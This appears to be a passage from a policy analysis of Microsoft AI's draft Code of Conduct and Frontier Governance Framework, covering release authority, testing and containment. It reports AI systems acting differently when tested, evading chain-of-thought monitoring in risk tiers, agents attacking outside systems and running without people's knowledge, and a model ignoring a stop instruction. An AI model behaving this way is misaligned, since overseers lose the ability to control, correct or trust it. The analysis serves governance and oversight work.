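Mynavi News' *「AIは人間ではなく道具」Microsoftが示したAI行動規範、Anthropicとの違いは* (2026) compares this with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which leaves open whether Claude has moral status. The article points out that Anthropic also expects Claude to accept human oversight, so the companies disagree more about what a model is than about whether people should control it.

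#### How the Code ranks conflicting instructions

The Code's own rules have the highest authority, followed by the policies of the operator (the business that builds a product on the model) and then the user's instructions. Operators and users can adjust a model's default behaviour, but they can't override the Absolute Constraints, which include a ban on helping with weapons of mass destruction, or the Human Control Requirements.

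There are some exceptions. SMARTmania's *Microsoft své AI přikázal, že se nikdy nesmí bránit vypnutí* reports that the strictness of oversight is "sometimes configurable". Organisations working in cyber defence, national security or dual-use research can also seek capabilities outside the normal range through a special review in Microsoft-approved channels. It matters a great deal whether such a review could relax an Absolute Constraint, such as the ban on offensive cyberoperations. Government security agencies seem the customers most likely to ask for this.

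Help Net Security reports that when no absolute rule settles a request, a model should weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the downside of refusing a legitimate request. It should consider how large the harm would be, whether people could reverse it and how directly the answer would contribute to it. The safety training for MAI-Thinking-1 used a similar balance.

#### Testing and enforcement

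Microsoft AI has started a programme of tests to go with the Code. According to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), the first version covers 15 behaviours, from transparency to support for human autonomy, and breaks each into smaller traits that an evaluator can score.

In one scenario, someone tells a model to stop a partly complete file transfer. The model should stop, but it shouldn't undo the part it has already finished. The case is well chosen because undoing that part may seem helpful, but it would be a further action that nobody authorised.

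The examples, like MAI-Thinking-1's red teaming, consist only of conversations, so they don't show what a model would do if given control of the files. Microsoft AI created them with MAI-Thinking-1, so they may also miss situations that the model wouldn't generate. According to InfoCom, Microsoft acknowledges that the behaviours can conflict and that nobody has settled on good measures of human wellbeing.

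SMARTmania found no outside verification in the draft Code and no penalty for breaking it. Microsoft AI refers instead to the company's existing safety, legal and audit processes, which the Code doesn't replace. Hennis notes that Microsoft AI calls the Code a "north star" and doesn't offer it as a guarantee of how models perform today. He advises customers to treat it "as evidence, not as a control", which seems right. For now, the Code is useful mainly because it describes some behaviours precisely enough for outsiders to test.

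#### What respondents said

The consultation ran until 25 October 2026. Microsoft AI asked for help with what it called the hard parts, including how to fix the right values in a model, how to define human flourishing, which wording is too loose to evaluate, and what happens when many agents interact. SMARTmania reports that the company promised to publish a summary of what it learned and changed, but wouldn't promise to adopt any particular suggestion.

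A search found no published responses, so the available criticism comes from journalists and consultants. They mostly object to the lack of enforcement and to the gap between the Code and current models, since Microsoft AI hasn't yet trained any model on the Code.

#### How the Code relates to the framework

According to Help Net Security, Microsoft AI designed the Code to work alongside the Frontier Governance Framework "where applicable" and alongside the general Responsible AI rules.

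The framework can apply to any frontier model that Microsoft develops, but the Code covers only MAI models. Hennis notes that the Code doesn't extend to other models merely because Microsoft uses or hosts them. In MDASH, for example, the Code would cover the small cybersecurity model but not the OpenAI model that handles the hardest tasks. Phi comes from other Microsoft teams, so it seems to fall outside the Code too.

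The draft could still fill a gap in the framework, which has no risk levels for loss of control. A rule against releasing any model that people can't interrupt, correct or shut down would set a pass-or-fail threshold for every MAI model, regardless of compute. To apply the rule, Microsoft would have to specify how often a model may resist in testing before it fails, how hard evaluators should try to provoke it, and who decides whether it passes.

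### Who can stop a release

Suleyman's team can hold back its own models, and this is probably the most common way a release gets delayed. The team also has the strongest reasons to release them, because it has promised frontier models by 2027.

The Office of Responsible AI, led by Natasha Crampton, is part of Microsoft's general Responsible AI program. The program's check before release would mean little if it couldn't delay a launch, but Microsoft hasn't published a rule that lets Crampton's office overrule a division as senior as Suleyman's.

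The Executive Officers or their delegates have the clearest power to refuse, because they make the final decision under the framework. Nothing in the framework would stop the officers from naming Suleyman himself as their delegate. But the final decision comes after the deeper assessment, and there is no public sign that any MAI model has formally reached that stage. The officers may never have had a decision to make under the framework about MAI-Thinking-1.

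Microsoft's board oversees the framework. Directors could presumably order management to stop a release, but Microsoft doesn't describe them as approving individual models.

The present role of the Deployment Safety Board is unclear. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) described it as a board that Microsoft ran jointly with OpenAI to review frontier models before release. Staff from Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board also helped the Phi-4 team in 2024. If the board still includes OpenAI, using it to review MAI models would be strange, because OpenAI would see a competitor's products early and have a say in their release. If Microsoft now runs it alone, it could be an important check on Suleyman's team, but Microsoft would need to explain what the board can veto.

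Microsoft's own rules give outsiders no formal power over a release. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and OpenAI quickly followed. SMARTmania reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed the idea the next day but made no such commitment for Microsoft.

Microsoft's published rules don't determine whose view would prevail if the AI Red Team thought a new MAI model was too dangerous to release, Suleyman disagreed, and the model was below the framework's legal thresholds.

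## Whether the framework suits a company building its own frontier models

That disagreement could hardly have arisen in 2023, when Microsoft left most frontier training to OpenAI. A critic might argue that Microsoft wrote the framework around distributing OpenAI's models, as it did then, and that the framework fits badly now that the company trains its own.

### Did Microsoft write it for OpenAI's models?

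The best evidence for the claim is older than the framework. In October 2023, Microsoft (2023) described its safety practices to the British government. For frontier models, it relied on an arrangement with OpenAI:

1. OpenAI developed the model on Microsoft's supercomputers, under its own safety practices.
2. If the model met capability thresholds that the two companies had defined together, their teams prepared a file on its risks, tests and safeguards.
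3. The joint Deployment Safety Board, whose process dated from 2021, reviewed the model before its first release. GPT-4 went through this review.
4. Microsoft then checked separately how the model behaved inside a product, with extra safeguards around it.

Microsoft advised readers to read OpenAI's answers alongside its own for the full picture. It only briefly mentioned models it "may" train, repeating its July promise of outside testing and adding that the tests would cover biosecurity and cybersecurity.

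Sixteen months later, in the 2025 version of the framework, Microsoft names no OpenAI model and doesn't mention the joint board. Several of the framework's duties make sense only for a company that controls the training, because a distributor can't screen a partner's model halfway through pre-training, fine-tune it to bring out its full abilities, or pause its development. In the 2026 version, Microsoft says more explicitly that the framework governs "first party" development, although the phrase appears only in the appendix entries on loss of control and manipulation.

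Some of the framework's wording could suggest that it was designed for distributing other companies' models. The 2025 trigger included any model that Microsoft "otherwise expects may have frontier capabilities", whether or not Microsoft had trained it, and in early 2025 OpenAI's models fitted that description best. Many of the safeguards also apply at release, the stage a distributor controls, but this is common even among developers that sell only their own models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, counts deployment safeguards in all twelve published policies and conditions for halting development in only eight, including Microsoft's.

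The claim misdescribes the framework's text. A fairer criticism is that Microsoft wrote rules for a kind of model it barely made at the time, while its contract with OpenAI still limited what it could train. It had little chance to see how the rules would work in practice. Four parts of the framework seem poorly suited to a company now trying to build frontier models: its legal scope, its treatment of loss of control, the executives' final say, and its coverage of training and internal use.

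### A capable model that costs little to train

The 2026 version of the framework screens models mainly by the criteria in frontier laws, which rely heavily on compute, but Microsoft's engineers keep getting more capability out of less compute. MAI-Code-1-Flash roughly matches MAI-Thinking-1 in coding and science with about a seventh of the active parameters. The screen can therefore miss a small, specialised model that the 2025 version would have caught by considering its developers' aims. Suleyman's preference for narrow, expert systems makes this problem worse, because a narrow system can be dangerous in one field without being large.

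There are good arguments for the change. Outsiders could never check what a team was aiming for, but a regulator can ask for compute figures. Legal duties also carry penalties. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The law also seems to make companies publish more. Microsoft says it published a data summary and a model card for MAI-Image-1 under the EU's code of practice, although a search found neither.

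Microsoft also tests models that the frontier laws may not reach. In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft says its central teams evaluate more capable general-purpose models under the general program. Over the past year, these teams added benchmarks for biology research and agentic tasks and put more emphasis on offensive cyber risks. The report lists agentic risks and cyber misuse among the main risks developers identified for MAI-Thinking-1, but Microsoft AI's own red team didn't test agentic tool use.

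This testing is reassuring about Microsoft's habits, but the framework doesn't require it for models outside the legal scope, so Microsoft could drop it without amending the framework. Microsoft should keep the legal trigger and restore the old test of aims and expectations beside it. It would then screen a model if the law covers it, or if its developers are aiming for frontier capabilities, as the 2025 version defined them, or expect that it may have them. Few models would meet the restored test, and the teams already run most of the benchmarks.

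### No threshold for loss of control

Suleyman says he wants superintelligence that people can always control. Loss of control is therefore the risk most relevant to his team's purpose, yet Microsoft has set no risk levels for it.

Microsoft's published framework has no risk tiers for loss of control, which may become a legal problem. The EU's code of practice, as METR quotes it, requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. Microsoft may have given European regulators a fuller document, but the published text wouldn't meet this requirement for a model with systemic risk.

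Other developers have at least made a start. OpenAI has three tiers for loss of control:

| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks, but below expert level; deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations |
| 2 | Roughly matches a human expert on long tasks; can reliably evade many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its chain-of-thought |
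| 3 | Beats top experts on most complex projects; is stealthy enough that monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control |

OpenAI calls most of this scheme exploratory, and it would be hard to apply because an evaluator would have to show that a model can reliably avoid detection when the evidence is that nobody detected it. One way is to instruct a model to hide flaws in its work and see whether experts find them. This measures the ability without waiting for the model to misbehave by itself. A test like that could support a provisional threshold at Microsoft too.

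Microsoft's own research partly supports its caution. The transparency report describes a study in which reasoning models behaved differently when they detected a test. They were more likely to comply with harmful requests if the prompt presented the situation as hypothetical or free of consequences. If models react to the test itself, a precise pass mark could give false confidence.

The framework partly addresses this risk through its thresholds for autonomy, since a model that can't work for long without help will probably struggle to stay out of human control for long. But these thresholds are only a partial substitute, because they measure how much a model can do, not whether it obeys. A model rated medium could still ignore an instruction to stop partway through an hour-long task, and with access to an important system, it could do a lot of damage in that hour.

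Microsoft can reasonably say that it can't yet measure loss of control well, but having no provisional rule while building towards superintelligence is much harder to justify. Without one, the pause clause depends entirely on how worried the company's leaders feel. The release rule in Microsoft AI's draft Code of Conduct could fill part of the gap if the company moved it into the framework and attached a test to it.

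### Executives with a product to sell

If Microsoft decides that a partner's new model is too dangerous to resell, it loses a product but can offer customers another. If it trained the model itself, it also loses what it spent on chips and staff time, and it might break a public promise, such as Suleyman's promise of frontier models by 2027. The people who approve a release therefore face more pressure than they did when Microsoft depended on OpenAI. They have also lost the check provided by the joint board, which included people from a second company, although that company had its own commercial interest in the release.

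The approving officers are likely Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, and Scott has a direct stake as chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI. The two lead the Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly for oversight and includes vice presidents from engineering and sales. Including them helps get rules adopted across the company, but it doesn't make the council independent of the business.

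Still, someone has to be senior enough to stop a very expensive project, and such people nearly always have commercial duties. Even excellent reports from an independent reviewer without that authority might be ignored. Microsoft's officers also face some checks. The framework is subject to independent internal audit and board oversight, and responsible AI leaders report regularly to the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of twelve developers zero for involving internal audit, so Microsoft's commitment to an audit deserves some credit.

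Other companies haven't solved the problem either. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated executive risk officer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies, recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It also describes as unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without executive approval. The index doesn't grade Microsoft, which therefore currently gets less of this scrutiny than the companies it wants to catch up with. Its selection of companies was based partly on leaderboard rankings in April 2026, before MAI-Thinking-1 came out.

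At Microsoft, nobody outside the business has a stated power to block a decision beforehand. Audits and board meetings usually review decisions after they are made. Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, reviews every change to the framework before Microsoft adopts it, but the framework gives her no defined role in approving a model. Requiring her written agreement, or a published explanation when the officers overrule her, would leave the decision with senior people and make it harder for them to ignore a warning.

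### Harm before release

A framework built around release is poorly suited to harm that a model does before release. In 2026, other developers' agents reached outside systems during training runs or tests, with no customer involved. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face. Models that employees use internally are a related concern. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without people's knowledge.

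Suppose the same thing had happened at Microsoft, with an unreleased model breaking out of a cybersecurity test. The 2026 version would have applied unevenly:

| Clause | Would it have applied? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Screening during and after training | Yes, if the model was in scope | Early warning that the model was capable, but no check on whether it stayed inside the test |
| Baseline security | Yes, if the model was in scope | Some protection, mainly for the model's weights |
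| Stronger security | Only after a high or critical rating | Possibly too late |
| Incident response | Probably | Investigation, fixes, and reports to regulators and affected customers as appropriate |
| Pause clause | Yes, if Microsoft found a risk it couldn't sufficiently mitigate | A halt to development, after the event |
| Executive approval | No | None, because the officers approve deployment |
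| Phased release and customer guidance | No | None, because there were no users yet |

Part of the problem is that Microsoft raises a model's security after evaluators rate it high or critical, and they need the deeper capability assessment to reach that rating. That assessment includes capability elicitation, so evaluators deliberately make the model better at carrying out attacks while it may have only baseline security.

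Protecting a model from theft is also different from containing it. A thief has to copy the model's weights, a huge file, out of the company's network, so a bandwidth limit can delay the theft for days. An agent attacking another company needs to send very little data. Even at one megabyte per second, 100 kilobytes of attack code would get out in a tenth of a second. To contain the agent, Microsoft would have to control which systems the agent can contact and monitor what it does on them.

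Microsoft clearly knows how to isolate dangerous tests, since its AI Red Team ran the benchmarks for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash on a network cut off from the internet. But the framework doesn't require isolation, so another team could follow every clause and still run a dangerous test on a connected network. The incident clause has a similar but smaller gap. It mentions reports to regulators and affected customers, but not to an unrelated company whose systems a Microsoft agent has broken into.

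#### Does internal use count as deployment?

Microsoft doesn't define deployment in the framework. It refers to models "developed, used, and deployed by Microsoft", which suggests that use and deployment are different. If so, Microsoft could let thousands of employees use a new model for months before the officers had to approve it. But in its transparency report, Microsoft uses the word for giving employees an AI tool. If the framework uses it in the same sense, internal use needs approval too.

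The general program provides some protection. When Microsoft gave its engineers GitHub Copilot, it started with a few teams, restricted which models could work on more sensitive code, and kept people reviewing changes. These rules are good for a coding assistant, but they don't clearly cover a research agent that helps train its own successor, which is the kind of internal use that should worry a superintelligence lab most. Such an agent might never become a product, yet it could access the training code, the computing cluster and the weights of other models.

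Microsoft can fairly say that its framework covers development better than many, because screening starts before a model is finished and the pause clause expressly includes development. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, while Microsoft kept its wording unchanged in 2026. But a pause helps only after someone has noticed the danger. Of the four strains, this one seems the most serious, because the incidents have already happened elsewhere and the missing rules are fairly easy to write.

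California law requires large frontier developers to describe how they manage risk from internal deployments, as Stelling and colleagues point out. Microsoft lists that law among the reasons for its 2026 revision but added no separate section on internal use. It would probably need one if it trained a model above the state's compute threshold.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind handle the same gaps

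OpenAI uses two documents where Microsoft uses one. OpenAI wrote the first, also called the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the frontier laws, so it covers the models those laws cover. The second, the Preparedness Framework, contains OpenAI's own approach to severe risks and doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. A dangerous model trained with little compute could therefore fall outside the first document and still be subject to the second. The 2025 version of Microsoft's framework was closer to the Preparedness Framework, but Microsoft gave up much of the coverage that didn't depend on the law when it adopted a legal scope in 2026.

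OpenAI's legal framework covers internal use "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. The Preparedness Framework goes further for models that reach OpenAI's critical level. The version that METR compared in December 2025 required safeguards during the development of these models, whether or not the company planned to release them. Microsoft would apply its strongest security to a critical model, but it describes most of its other safeguards as conditions for deployment.

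Google DeepMind has capability thresholds for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The Future of Life Institute also credits the company with adding internal deployment to its framework.

OpenAI's stronger wording hasn't guaranteed better results. The company already had its Preparedness Framework when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and the Future of Life Institute still recommends that it assess the risks of internal deployment before, rather than after, broad internal use. Microsoft could copy OpenAI's wording and have the same kind of accident. But a rule would at least give staff grounds to delay an internal launch, and outsiders could ask whether the company had followed it.

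### Microsoft's response

Microsoft's closest thing to a reply is its 2026 transparency report, which doesn't address these criticisms one by one. In it, Microsoft says it revised the framework partly in response to internal and external feedback, and that the update "clarifies" how it tracks loss of control and manipulation. "Clarifies" is generous, since in both entries Microsoft mostly says that research is continuing.

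The report discusses internal risk more openly than the framework does. In it, Microsoft acknowledges that agentic abilities can increase the risk of losing effective control, and that guardrails and monitoring matter during testing before deployment as well as afterwards. The report also describes a wider move from one-off assessments to continuous governance. But Microsoft moved the framework partly in the opposite direction by dropping the fixed six-month schedule for repeating the deeper assessment.

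The report also describes tools that would help with containment. Microsoft can give each agent a verifiable identity, limit which tools it may use and under what conditions, require a person's approval before an irreversible action, and record what the agent does. Administrators can block an agent or revoke its access. Microsoft presents these mainly as features for customers and for its own products. Its researchers might also use them on unreleased models, but the framework doesn't require it. Microsoft could close much of the gap by requiring its own agents in training to run under the controls it already sells.
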